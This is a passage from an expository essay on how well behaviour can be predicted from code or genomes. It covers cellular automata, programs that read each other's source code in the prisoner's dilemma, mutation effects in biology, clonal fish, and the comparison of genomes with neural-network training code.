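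Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules. They found none for the other 16, which include Rule 30 and even Rule 106, where a lone cell just moves left. They could not tell whether these 16 rules have no coarse-grained version or whether their computers were too slow to find one.

Some of the 240 coarse versions carry almost no information, so the count overstates how much can usefully be predicted. For Rule 110, which is capable of universal computation, Israeli and Goldenfeld found that the pattern 01010 can occur in the starting row but never afterwards. If each block of five cells is marked 1 when it contains this pattern and 0 otherwise, every mark is 0 from the first step onwards. This prediction is correct for all time but of little use. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they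 argue that almost all automata have a coarse version if the blocks are large enough, because large-scale rules tend to be simple, but this does not show that any of these versions answers a question somebody cares about.

Wolfram himself allowed that irreducible systems can have some "superficial" reducibility, so the disagreement is largely about how much of what we want to know can be predicted from it. The same issue arises with trained models: one might use statistics to forecast a model's average error before training and still not know how it will answer a particular question.

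### Programs that read each other's code

Sometimes a program has to predict another program's behaviour to decide what to do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. A player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so in the ordinary game both defect and get 1 point each instead of 2.

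Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered what happens if each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. He proposed this one:

```
if my_program == other_program: cooperate
else:                           defect
```

If both players submit this program, the texts match and both programs cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to switch. The program avoids Rice's theorem because it only compares the two texts and doesn't predict what the other program will do.

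The drawback of cooperating only with an identical program is extreme sensitivity to small changes in the text. If one player's copy contains an added space, the texts differ, both programs defect, and each player loses a point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) makes the same observation about an added comment. In an ordinary program, adding a space or comment is the clearest example of a neutral change, but here it changes the outcome because another program reads the text.

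An obvious remedy is to run the other program and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability without running the opponent, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the result, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs that rely on simulation treat two opponents alike if they act alike, so adding a space to an opponent's code makes no difference.

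In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use proofs instead. Their program FairBot searches for a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. As long as arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

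The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here, P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and P will be true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

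The argument depends only on what the programs do, not on how they are written, so two FairBots still cooperate if their code has different spacing or is in different programming languages. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, even though defecting would earn 3 points instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators.

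None of this contradicts Rice's theorem, because FairBot does not correctly classify every opponent. When it finds no proof, it defects, even if the opponent would have cooperated. A practical version would search only for proofs up to a certain length, and Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their programs are often very inefficient.

If the players were trained models, their code would have to include the weights. Under Tennenholtz's rule, a difference in a single weight would then end cooperation, even if it never affected an output. FairBot could still cooperate despite that difference, but it would need a proof of what the other model does, and existing verifiers cannot produce one for a large language model.

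## How do small genetic changes produce large changes in an organism?

Changing a single character in a genome, as in a program, can have a large effect or none. DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical units called bases, abbreviated A, C, G and T. A human genome has about three billion bases, and nearly every cell in the body carries two versions of the genome, one from each parent.

A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells copy into a related molecule, RNA. In most cases, the cell then uses the RNA as the pattern for a protein, a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. The cell reads the RNA three bases at a time, and each triplet either adds one of twenty amino acids to the chain or ends it.

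Only 1% to 2% of the human genome specifies proteins. Part of the rest regulates genes, affecting when, where and how strongly cells use them. For example, when certain proteins attach to a stretch of DNA called an enhancer, they raise the activity of a gene that may lie far away on the same chromosome. Liver cells and nerve cells contain practically the same genes but differ because they use different ones.

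An organism's genotype is its genetic sequence, and its phenotype is the body and behaviour that develop from that sequence. How much a genetic change alters the phenotype depends largely on what the changed DNA does.

### One base that changes a protein

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, consists of four chains of two kinds. In one kind, the beta chain, the sixth of 146 amino acids is normally glutamic acid, which the triplet GAG specifies. In people with sickle-cell disease, the middle base is T instead of A, which makes the triplet GTG. GTG specifies valine, so every beta chain their cells make has valine in that position.

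Glutamic acid carries an electric charge and mixes well with water, whereas valine repels water. When the altered haemoglobin gives up its oxygen, the valine fits into a pocket on a neighbouring haemoglobin molecule, and the two molecules stick together. A red blood cell contains hundreds of millions of haemoglobin molecules, so they can join into long, stiff fibres that bend the cell into a sickle shape. Sickled cells block small blood vessels and break down early, which causes pain, anaemia and organ damage.

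The change is drastic because of what valine does in that position, and other changes to the same triplet have quite different results. Nine single-base changes to GAG are possible, and these are three of them:

```
GAG -> GAA   glutamic acid   same protein as before
GAG -> AAG   lysine          haemoglobin C: at most mild anaemia
GAG -> GTG   valine          haemoglobin S: sickle-cell disease
```

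The last two lines describe people who inherited the sickle-cell variant from both parents. Someone with only one copy also makes normal haemoglobin, which interrupts the fibres, so they are usually healthy. One copy also gives considerable protection against severe malaria, which is why the variant is common where malaria is or used to be common. Whether this base change harms someone therefore depends on their other copy of the gene and their environment.

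### One base that changes a growth signal

Achondroplasia is the most common form of dwarfism. Adults with it are about 1.3 metres tall on average, with short arms and legs and a trunk of nearly ordinary length. Almost all of them have a change to the same DNA letter in a gene called FGFR3, from G to A or, less often, to C. Both changes replace glycine with arginine at position 380 of the gene's protein, which has about 800 amino acids.

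The protein is a receptor in the cell's outer membrane that passes on a signal when a growth factor attaches to it from outside. In the growth plates, the layers of cartilage near the ends of a child's bones, this signal slows growth. The altered receptor signals too strongly, so the bones grow too little throughout childhood. Unlike the sickle-cell variant, which gives haemoglobin a new property, the FGFR3 variant only strengthens a signal that every child's body uses.

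One copy of the mutated gene is enough to cause achondroplasia, because the normal receptors made from the other copy can't cancel the excess signal. Most people with the condition have parents of ordinary height, and the mutation arose in the egg or sperm.

### A switch gene in the wrong place

Some genes control many others. Hox genes, for example, are active in different zones along the body of a developing animal. They encode proteins that attach to DNA and switch other genes on or off, which determines the structures each zone develops. In fruit flies, the Hox gene Antennapedia is normally active in the middle part of the body, where the legs grow. In certain mutants it is also active in the head, and these flies have legs in place of antennae.

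Building a leg takes a large number of genes, which every cell of the fly already has. The mutation only activates them in the wrong place. In 1987 the Swiss biologist Walter Gehring and his colleagues confirmed this with flies carrying an extra copy of the Antennapedia gene that heat could switch on. When they warmed the larvae at the right stage, the adults had legs on their heads.

In many Antennapedia mutants, the protein is normal, but a piece of chromosome has broken out and rejoined in reverse, which puts the gene under the control of another gene's regulatory DNA. Such an inversion can span a huge number of bases, although it takes only two breaks. The length of a mutation doesn't reliably predict its effect, and the same is true of edits to a program's text.

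Most mutations that rearrange a body, such as one that puts a leg on the head, cause large changes that are of little use to the organism, so they can't by themselves explain how one species came to differ from another.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees differ greatly in anatomy and behaviour, although their proteins are almost the same. In the 1970s, the geneticists Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson compared the two species using all the methods then available, including comparing protein sequences and measuring how readily single strands of DNA from the two species paired up. Pray, in *Evolutionists Present Their 1.3% Solution*, writes that every method gave the same genetic similarity, 98.7%.

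A diagram from King and Wilson's work, which Carr (2010) reproduces in *Contrasting patterns of Organismal versus Molecular Evolution*, shows a smaller genetic distance between humans and chimpanzees than between fruit fly species that look identical. It also shows that the human and chimpanzee lineages have changed genetically by about the same amount since their common ancestor, but that the human lineage has changed far more in anatomy and way of life. The amount of protein change was evidently a bad predictor of how much the animal changed.

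In *Evolution at two levels in humans and chimpanzees* (1975), King and Wilson proposed that the major biological differences between the two species come from mutations that affect gene regulation. A protein used in many tissues may be hard to alter without causing harm in one of them, but a change to one enhancer can alter a gene's activity in a single tissue at one stage of development.

King and Wilson argued by elimination. They had no regulatory mutations to point to, and they presented the idea as a proposal. The high average similarity they reported also doesn't rule out large effects from a few altered proteins. The normal and sickle-cell beta chains of haemoglobin, for example, are more than 99% identical.

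#### What "99 per cent the same" counts

Humans and chimpanzees are often said to share about 99% of their DNA, a figure Wong repeats in *Tiny Genetic Differences between Humans and Other Primates Pervade the Genome*. That figure covers only the stretches that researchers can line up base by base. It leaves out DNA that only one species has, and DNA that has been copied or moved around so much that nobody can tell which pieces correspond.

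Suppose two stretches of DNA line up over 1,000 bases, with ten single-base differences, and one stretch also contains an extra 150 bases. They are 99% identical if we count only the bases that line up, but 86% identical (990 out of 1,150) if we count the full length of the longer stretch. Only eleven mutations may have produced these differences, because a single mutation can insert all 150 bases.

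Until recently, researchers could not measure the second kind of difference well because they could not assemble the most repetitive parts of ape genomes. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) published nearly gapless genomes of six species: the chimpanzee, the bonobo, the gorilla, two orangutan species and the siamang, a gibbon. They found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match in another. These unmatched stretches covered 5 to 15 times as many bases as single-base differences did.

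These percentages are for apes in general, not specifically for humans and chimpanzees. They also overstate the biological difference. Yoo and colleagues attribute them partly to the technical difficulty of aligning repeats, and much of the unmatched DNA lies in highly repetitive regions, such as those around the centres and near the ends of chromosomes. The researchers found counterparts of 99.0% to 99.6% of human genes in the other apes.

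The unmatched DNA does contain some genes, however. Yoo and colleagues estimate that each species has gained, duplicated or lost slightly more than 1,000 genes compared with humans. They mention several human-only genes that other researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex, including SRGAP2C and NOTCH2NL. Both arose when an older gene was duplicated. King and Wilson's contrast between altered proteins and altered regulation does not cover this kind of change.

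All of these methods give every base the same weight, so no single percentage can measure how different the two species are. Even a 1% difference amounts to some 30 million bases, and researchers have to change these one or a few at a time to find out which ones matter.

#### A human enhancer in mice

One way to choose candidates is to look for DNA that hardly changed during most of mammalian evolution and then changed quickly in the human lineage. The long stability suggests that the sequence does something important, and the later burst of change suggests that its function may have changed. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* reports about 3,000 known human-accelerated regions, averaging 260 bases in length. About 96% of them lie outside the parts of genes that specify proteins, and almost half may be enhancers. The 96% figure fits King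 and Wilson's proposal but is not strong evidence for it, because about 98% of the whole genome doesn't specify proteins either.

The best-studied example is HARE5, an enhancer about 1,200 bases long. According to *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression*, the human version has changed at ten bases and the chimpanzee version at six since the two lineages separated. HARE5 raises the activity of the gene Frizzled-8, whose protein is a receptor for a growth signal in the developing brain.

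In 2015 researchers at Duke University bred mice with an added Frizzled-8 gene under the control of either the human or the chimpanzee enhancer. Rood reports in *Bigger Brains* that brains with the human version grew 12% larger. But *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* points out that the activity of an added gene depends on where in the genome it ends up, and that the researchers had not controlled for this.

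Members of the same laboratory later avoided this problem by replacing the mouse's own HARE5 with the human version, in its normal place. Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025) report the results in *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*. The mice had a significantly larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, and it contained more neurons that excite other neurons. The Debrief reported a 6.5% increase in brain size, about half the earlier figure.

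The enhancer works through radial glia, the stem cells that give rise to the neurons of the cortex. With the human version, more of their daughter cells initially remain stem cells, and the larger pool then produces more neurons. Because the pool multiplies with each round of division, a small change in the cells' behaviour can compound. Suppose each daughter cell has a probability p of remaining a stem cell, so that the pool grows by a factor of 2p per round. After ten rounds, the pool is 6.2 times its original size if p is 0.60 and 7.3 times if p is 0.61, so raising p by one percentage point makes the pool 18% larger. These numbers are illustrative, and real values of p change as the brain develops.

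Liu and colleagues used human and chimpanzee cells, including organoids (small clumps of brain-like tissue grown in a dish), to trace the stronger activity to four bases specific to humans. When they gave human cells the chimpanzee's four bases, fewer stem cells divided. They did not make a mouse with the chimpanzee enhancer, so the difference in brain size comes from comparing the human enhancer with the mouse one, and these differ at more than those four bases.

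*Nature*'s referees also doubted the size of the effect. In the published peer reviews of *A human-specific enhancer*, one put the increase in the first version of the manuscript at about 6%, while another called it "extremely mild" at 2% to 3%. A third asked whether the mice were simply bigger. Liu and colleagues replied that the cortex was still larger after they corrected for body weight. When they recounted the neurons by a better method, the increase held in three-week-old mice but was no longer significant in newborns. Debra Silver, who led the study, told SciTechDaily that with just four changes in one enhancer, "the changes we are seeing are subtle". A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so HARE5 can account for only a small part of the difference.

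The evidence from other accelerated regions is less direct. Neuroscience News' *Genetic Switch May Be Key to Human Brain's Unique Abilities* describes HAR123, a 442-base enhancer. Mice that lack it are worse at adapting their behaviour when circumstances change. This shows that the enhancer affects mouse behaviour, but not what the changes in the human version do. The human and chimpanzee versions differed only subtly in their effects on developing nerve cells.

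#### A human protein in mice

Researchers have used NOVA1, a protein in nerve cells, to test the opposite possibility, that a change in a protein matters. NOVA1 attaches to RNA and influences splicing, the step in which a cell cuts sections out of an RNA copy of a gene before using it. By cutting out different sections, a cell can make several proteins from one gene. Mice without NOVA1 die soon after birth. At position 197, Neanderthals and most mammals have the amino acid isoleucine, but almost all modern humans have valine. In *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025) found isoleucine in only six of 650,058 human sequences.

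Tajima and colleagues edited mice to carry the human version by changing one base from A to G, and compared them with littermates. The mice grew normally, and the altered protein attached to RNA as tightly as the original. In the midbrain, only one gene differed in activity, but the researchers found 720 differences in splicing. The affected genes included four of the 22 that databases link to vocal behaviour, where chance would give fewer than one on average.

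They then recorded the ultrasonic calls of week-old pups separated from their mothers, 41 with two copies of the human version and 40 with none. Both groups called about equally often, but the pups with the human version used fewer syllables with jumps in pitch, and a larger share of those syllables were high. Pups with one copy were in between, which strengthens the case that the variant was responsible. In courting adult males, 13 per group, those with the human version made certain long syllables slightly lower, and their highest ones varied more in pitch.

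It is doubtful that these differences matter to mice. When Tajima and colleagues played recordings of both kinds of pup to mothers, the mothers showed no preference. The figure of 720 from the splicing analysis is also uncertain, because it comes from four animals per group and a lenient statistical threshold, and on most of the affected RNAs the researchers found no sign of NOVA1 attaching. The mouse brain also has a closely related protein, NOVA2, that already has valine in the corresponding position.

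Tajima and colleagues suggest that the variant may have contributed to the evolution of spoken language. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that changing one amino acid can alter the calls of an animal whose calls are largely innate. Studying the six people with the older version would be more informative, but their data are anonymous, so nobody can check how they speak.

The experiments on HARE5 and NOVA1 each found a small but measurable effect, so they don't settle whether changes in regulation or in proteins matter more. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* argues that many changes in regulatory DNA should be expected to have small effects, and that a trait may depend on a few changes with large effects or many with small ones.

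### Why most mutations do little

Every child is born with roughly 60 to 70 single-base changes that neither parent carried. Most have no detectable effect because they fall in DNA whose exact sequence hardly matters.

Population geneticists measure a mutation by its effect on fitness, meaning the average number of surviving offspring. If the usual fitness is 1, a carrier of the mutation has fitness 1 + s. A lethal mutation has s = −1, and one that raises the number of offspring by 1% has s = 0.01. The distribution of fitness effects describes how often new mutations have each value of s.

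In *The distribution of fitness effects of new mutations* (2007), Adam Eyre-Walker and Peter Keightley reviewed the evidence, including studies of organisms that had accumulated mutations in the laboratory and statistical analyses of DNA in natural populations. They concluded that beneficial mutations are rare, and that the effects of harmful ones range from lethal to almost nothing without clustering around a typical value. The proportion of mutations with each kind of effect differs between species, and between DNA that specifies proteins and DNA that doesn't. An average value of s would therefore be a poor guide to the effect of any particular mutation, as was true of random edits to software.

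In population genetics, a mutation can have an effect and still count as neutral. In a population with an effective size of N, chance outweighs selection when 2Ns is between about −1 and 1, where s is the mutation's effect on fitness. Tajima and colleagues estimate that s is 0.00082 for the human version of NOVA1, or about eight extra surviving offspring per 10,000, and that 2Ns is 19. This implies that N is about 11,600. At that size, selection can hardly act on a mutation whose effect on fitness is smaller than about 0.00004, but a change far too slight to notice in an individual can still spread through a whole species. The estimate for NOVA1 is uncertain because one of the two tests for selection only just reached significance, and Tajima and colleagues call that result only suggestive.

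#### How organisms absorb mutations

Mutations in functional DNA can also have little or no effect. Different triplets can specify the same amino acid, so some mutations leave the protein unchanged. Many proteins work about as well with one amino acid replaced by a similar one. If a mutation disables one copy of a gene, the copy from the other parent is often enough, and sometimes a different gene can do the same job.

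Geneticists have deleted yeast's roughly 6,000 genes one at a time. About four in five of the deletions leave it able to grow in a rich laboratory broth, because the broth is an easy environment to grow in. But when they grew the same strains under hundreds of other conditions, such as with scarce nutrients or added chemicals, nearly every deletion slowed growth in at least one of them.

Development also buffers organisms against genetic differences. In the 1940s, the British biologist Conrad Waddington noticed that wild animals of one species look remarkably alike despite their genetic differences. He used the term canalisation for the tendency of development to arrive at the same result. In 1998, Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist found that Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold and keep their shape, contributes to canalisation. When they reduced its activity in fruit flies,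 some flies developed deformed eyes, wings or legs, and the type of deformity depended on the strain. The flies had apparently already carried the responsible genetic variants without showing their effects. Later research suggests that part of the effect comes from new mutations, because Hsp90 also helps keep mobile pieces of DNA inactive.

Buffering lets genetic variants accumulate without visible effects, so the same mutation can have different effects in individuals who carry different hidden variants. A geneticist who has the full sequence of a gene may still need to know much of the rest of the genome to predict what a change to that gene will do.

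#### Thousands of small contributions

For many traits, no single variant has much influence. In 2022 the international GIANT consortium, using data from 5.4 million people, reported about 12,100 single-base variants associated with height. Most shift height by no more than a few millimetres. Together they account for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, and less in other groups, which made up a much smaller part of the data.

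Nearly all single-base changes have little or no effect on height, but the FGFR3 mutation that causes achondroplasia has a very large one. A common variant near a growth gene may alter the gene's activity slightly, while the FGFR3 mutation makes a brake on growth permanently too strong. Someone who studied only the common variants would have no reason to expect a single-base change to reduce a person's height by 40 centimetres.

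### Identical genes, different behaviour

The Amazon molly, a small freshwater fish, is well suited to testing whether genes and surroundings together fully determine behaviour. If they do, animals with the same genes and the same upbringing should behave alike. The species is all female, and a female needs sperm from a related species to start her eggs developing. The male's genes do not normally enter the offspring, so the young are clones of their mother. They need no parental care, so a researcher can separate them on the day they are born.

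In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (2017), Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf raised cloned fish in identical compartments. Some fish lived alone from birth, while others first spent 7 or 28 days with three siblings. At seven weeks old, each fish swam in an empty circular tank on four days, and a computer measured how far it went in five minutes.

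Repeated measurements are necessary because a fish may swim further on one day than on another for no lasting reason. Bierbach and colleagues divided the variation into two parts, lasting differences among the fish and day-to-day variation within each fish, and calculated

```
repeatability = among / (among + within)
```

The repeatability would be 0 if all the fish had the same typical activity and 1 if each always swam its own fixed distance. It was about 0.3 for the 31 fish that had lived alone. Being with other fish early in life made no significant difference. The clones also varied about as much as fish of a related, sexually reproducing species that the researchers had measured similarly.

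The fish can't have had exactly the same surroundings. Water passed between the compartments, so each fish may have smelled slightly different things, and live food does not spread evenly. Bierbach and colleagues mention theories in which such tiny differences reinforce themselves. For example, a fish that happens to explore a little more has different experiences, which may lead it to explore even more. The fish may also have differed epigenetically, in chemical marks and similar features that affect how cells use their genes without changing the DNA sequence.

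A larger study has since shown that some of the differences come from the mother. In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) filmed 107 newborn clones for 12 hours a day over their first four weeks. Half of the tanks received water from a tank with a predatory fish. The exposed fish swam more slowly and stayed closer to their shelter, but they differed from one another as much as the unexposed fish did.

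Gallagher and colleagues could also separate differences between mothers from differences between individual offspring:

```
share of variation           swimming speed    use of shelter
which mother                      66%                2%
which individual                   6%               27%
variation within a fish           28%               71%
```

Swimming speed varied far more between the offspring of different mothers than among the offspring of the same mother. All the mothers came from the same clonal line and had lived in similar conditions, and a mother's own speed did not predict her offspring's. Gallagher and colleagues suspect that the mothers differed in what they supplied to their eggs, such as nutrients or hormones, or in epigenetic marks. The 66% estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 13 mothers, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to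 89%. Bierbach and colleagues had earlier found no clear influence of the mother on activity, but they had only seven mothers, all sisters from one brood.

Most of the lasting differences in how the fish used their shelter were between siblings that shared a genotype, a mother and a type of tank, so differences between mothers can't explain them. The differences became more consistent with age, as one would expect if small early differences reinforce themselves, though the study did not identify those early differences.

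The pattern also appears in other animals. *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* cites similar findings in inbred mice, clonal aphids and genetically identical fruit flies. Individual flies differ, for instance, in whether they tend to turn left or right.

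## How far does the comparison between a genome and training code hold?

People compared heredity with the code of a learning machine before many such machines existed. Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could pass for a person in written conversation, and guessed that the program would need about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people working at his pace would have needed about fifty years to write it. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program that resembled a child's mind, and then educating it.

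Turing proposed that an experimenter teach one "child machine", see how well it learned, and then try another. He likened the machine's initial structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness doesn't have to wait for a random change to fix it.

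Turing expected the teacher of a child machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent, especially when the machine had a well-tried design. The teacher can make such predictions from experience with earlier machines of that design, without having read the program. Turing also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules fully describe how it will react. He answered that learning changes only a less basic set of rules and leaves the basic ones alone. In a neural network, the basic rules are the code that trains and runs it, and learning changes the weights.

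The comparison holds up to a point. A genome and training code are both fairly short texts that start a long process, and that process builds the brain or language model that produces the behaviour, neither of which is present in the fertilised egg or the training script.

### The genomic bottleneck

Each base takes two bits to record, so the roughly 3.1 billion bases of a human genome fit into 775 megabytes. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compares this with the information needed to list a brain's wiring. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 1,000 synapses, or connections to other neurons. Identifying one target neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits.

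```
genome:       3.1 × 10⁹ bases × 2 bits     =  6.2 × 10⁹ bits
wiring list:  10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits      =  3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits
```

The list is about 600,000 times too long for the genome, even if every base described only wiring. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans* doesn't have this bottleneck, because it has only 302 neurons and its genome could hold a complete table of their connections many times over.

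The calculation implies that a human genome must contain rules for wiring the brain, and that any detail those rules don't settle must come from experience or chance. It does not show that most of the brain's structure comes from experience, because a rule can describe a regular structure in much less space than a list of its connections. For example, the single rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" will wire a grid of any size.

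Zador and Turing differ on how much behaviour the genome's wiring rules settle. Turing pictured the child's brain as a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. Zador points to colts that walk within hours of birth and spiders that can hunt as soon as they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a young mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents. Evolution has evidently stored a good deal of behaviour in the wiring rules. A network that starts from random weights inherits none of this, so training has to supply both what evolution gave the animal and what the animal learns. Zador therefore thinks "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning".

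Zador's group later tested whether a small set of rules can hold a complex skill (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). They used a network with about 600,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits, and a second network, the "genome", with about 2,000 weights. The genome network takes the labels of two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. In each cycle, they trained the large network for a few steps, trained the genome network to reproduce the resulting weights, and then replaced the large network's weights with the genome network's approximation.

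A large network built in this way recognised 94% of new digits before any further training, compared with 10% for random weights and about 98% after full training. A smaller genome network, about a thousandth the size of the large network, still produced weights that scored 79%. When the researchers shuffled the weights, performance fell to chance, so the genome network had stored the arrangement of the weights, not just a suitable mix of values.

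The stored skill was narrow. When Shuvaev and colleagues trained the digit-reading network on pictures of clothing, it learned somewhat more slowly than a network with random weights. The early layers of a deeper network, which they had first trained on colour photographs, did give it a head start on reading house numbers. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports similar compression without loss of performance in networks with feedback loops, again on small tasks. None of these experiments imitates the biology of development, and they leave open whether compression on this scale could work for a whole brain.

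The genome network illustrates why an edit to a compact description can have wide effects. Changing one of its numbers can alter every connection in a layer of the large network, because the same small calculation produces them all. Editing a weight in the large network directly would alter only that connection.

### What kind of text is a genome?

In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) find problems with each of the usual metaphors for the genome. Every part of a blueprint matches a part of the product, but no stretch of DNA is a plan of the left hand. A program suggests explicit instructions that a machine carries out in order. A recipe is closer because it relies on the chemistry of baking without spelling it out, much as a genome relies on the physics of folding proteins and moving cells. But the metaphor is too vague to build a model on.

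They propose that a genome is more like a generative model, in particular part of a variational autoencoder, which is a neural network with a narrow middle. The first half, the encoder, compresses each training picture, say of a horse, into a few numbers. The second half, the decoder, turns those numbers back into a picture. After training, the decoder can produce pictures of new horses from new numbers. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the genome is the compressed middle, and the developing embryo is the decoder.

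The individual numbers in the middle usually don't correspond to simple features such as leg length. Each feature depends on many of the numbers, which also affect other features, much as geneticists find for traits such as height. Yet in some networks that generate faces, adjusting a suitable combination of the numbers changes only the apparent age or only adds a pair of glasses. Mitchell and Cheney use this to explain how breeders can select for one trait without changing all the others, even though hardly any genetic variant affects only one trait.

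The proposal explains facts that biologists already knew, and Mitchell and Cheney list what it leaves unexplained, including how evolution adjusts the right "weights". They also note that a new network normally starts with random weights and must do its own encoding, whereas an animal inherits a model already encoded through its ancestors' survival. In this picture the genome corresponds to something that has been through training, but Turing compared it to the structure of a machine that has yet to learn.

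Both pictures are partly right, because a genome is the product of a long process of selection and also the starting point for development. A training script is only a starting point. Programmers have improved such scripts by trial and error, but a language model's script contains almost none of the finished model's grammar, facts or habits, while a spider's genome somehow contains its ability to hunt.

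### Predicting traits from the sequence

If the comparison holds, success in reading genomes might indicate how well an inspector could read a training recipe. The most capable tools for reading genomes are themselves neural networks. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that takes a sequence of a million bases and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements along it, such as how active a gene is in a given tissue, where cells splice its RNA, and how accessible the DNA is to proteins. To estimate a mutation's effect, a user runs the model on the sequence with and without the mutation and compares the predictions.

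AlphaGenome equalled or beat the best competing models in 25 of 26 tests of this kind. In one case from leukaemia patients, three bases had replaced one. Simple inspection of the sequence would not have revealed the effect, but the model correctly predicted higher activity in *TAL1*, a cancer-related gene 7,500 bases away.

The size of a variant's effect on gene activity is much harder to predict than its direction. Avsec and colleagues compared a model's predictions with measured effects for 17,675 single-base variants known to alter a gene's activity. The correlation was 0.50, where 1 would mean the model ranked the effects perfectly. It dropped to 0.10 when they compared only the sizes of the effects, ignoring whether each variant raised or lowered activity.

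Differences between people are harder still to predict. *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* reports that four models that preceded AlphaGenome, when tested on the genomes of 421 people, explained little of the variation in gene activity from person to person. For the genes where the models did detect an effect, they often got its direction wrong. *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression* reports the same weakness in data from 839 people. Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026), in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, suggest that this happens because such models are generally trained on one reference genome, which contains only one version of each position. Their remedy is to train the models further on personal genomes paired with measurements.

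Even a perfect prediction of gene activity would not be enough to predict a trait. *Evolving computational paradigms for noncoding variant pathogenicity prediction* stresses that AlphaGenome estimates molecular effects, and that judging whether a variant causes disease takes further evidence about the tissue, the stage of development and the genes involved. For traits like height, geneticists make better predictions by adding up thousands of statistical associations than by modelling the mechanism. The resulting forecasts are useful for a population but imprecise for any single person.

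#### Is a genome an algorithm at all?

Some biologists think these limits are fundamental. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* argues that a genome is neither a blueprint nor an algorithm. The proteins that switch genes on work in shifting groups, and the same protein can activate a gene in one type of cell and suppress it in another. DNA also folds and refolds, which brings distant stretches together. No two skin cells do quite the same thing at a given moment. Diet, surroundings and, in humans, culture also matter, and none of these are in the sequence.

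All this counts against predicting an organism from its sequence alone. It does not separate genomes from code, since programs also respond to inputs and can make random choices. The dependence on context looks much the same in both cases:

```
W        = Train(code, data, seed)
organism = Develop(genome, egg, surroundings, chance)
```

The objection is stronger when it concerns DNA as a physical object. As an embryo grows, its cells pack away some stretches of DNA and attach chemical marks to others, which changes which stretches later cells can use. Mitchell and Cheney describe this as an organism building new decoders as it develops. The text of an ordinary training script does not change during a run, and how the computer stores it makes no difference.

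### Can a genome point to something the brain has yet to learn?

In 2022 Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), used the comparison to argue about where human values come from. People learn the concept of death during childhood, and nobody can predict which neurons will come to represent it. Turner concluded that the genome, which is fixed long before this learning happens, can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear, because there is no predictable place to attach it. The same goes for thoughts of cheating on a partner or of losing status.

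Sensory signals are different because the nerve cells leading from the eye are in predictable places. Genes could therefore build a crude detector for, say, a baby's face, and connect it to a feeling of reward. In Turner's view, genes supply such simple rewards and the general layout of the learning system, and people's more abstract values develop from these through experience.

Similarly, a programmer who wants an AI system to value trees can't write training code that refers to the system's concept of a tree, because that concept doesn't exist before training and nobody knows which weights will hold it. The code can refer only to things available from the start, such as the pixels of an image or a person pressing a button.

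Critics replied with evidence from behaviour genetics. Its central measure is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait, within some population, that goes with genetic differences:

```
heritability = genetic variation / total variation
```

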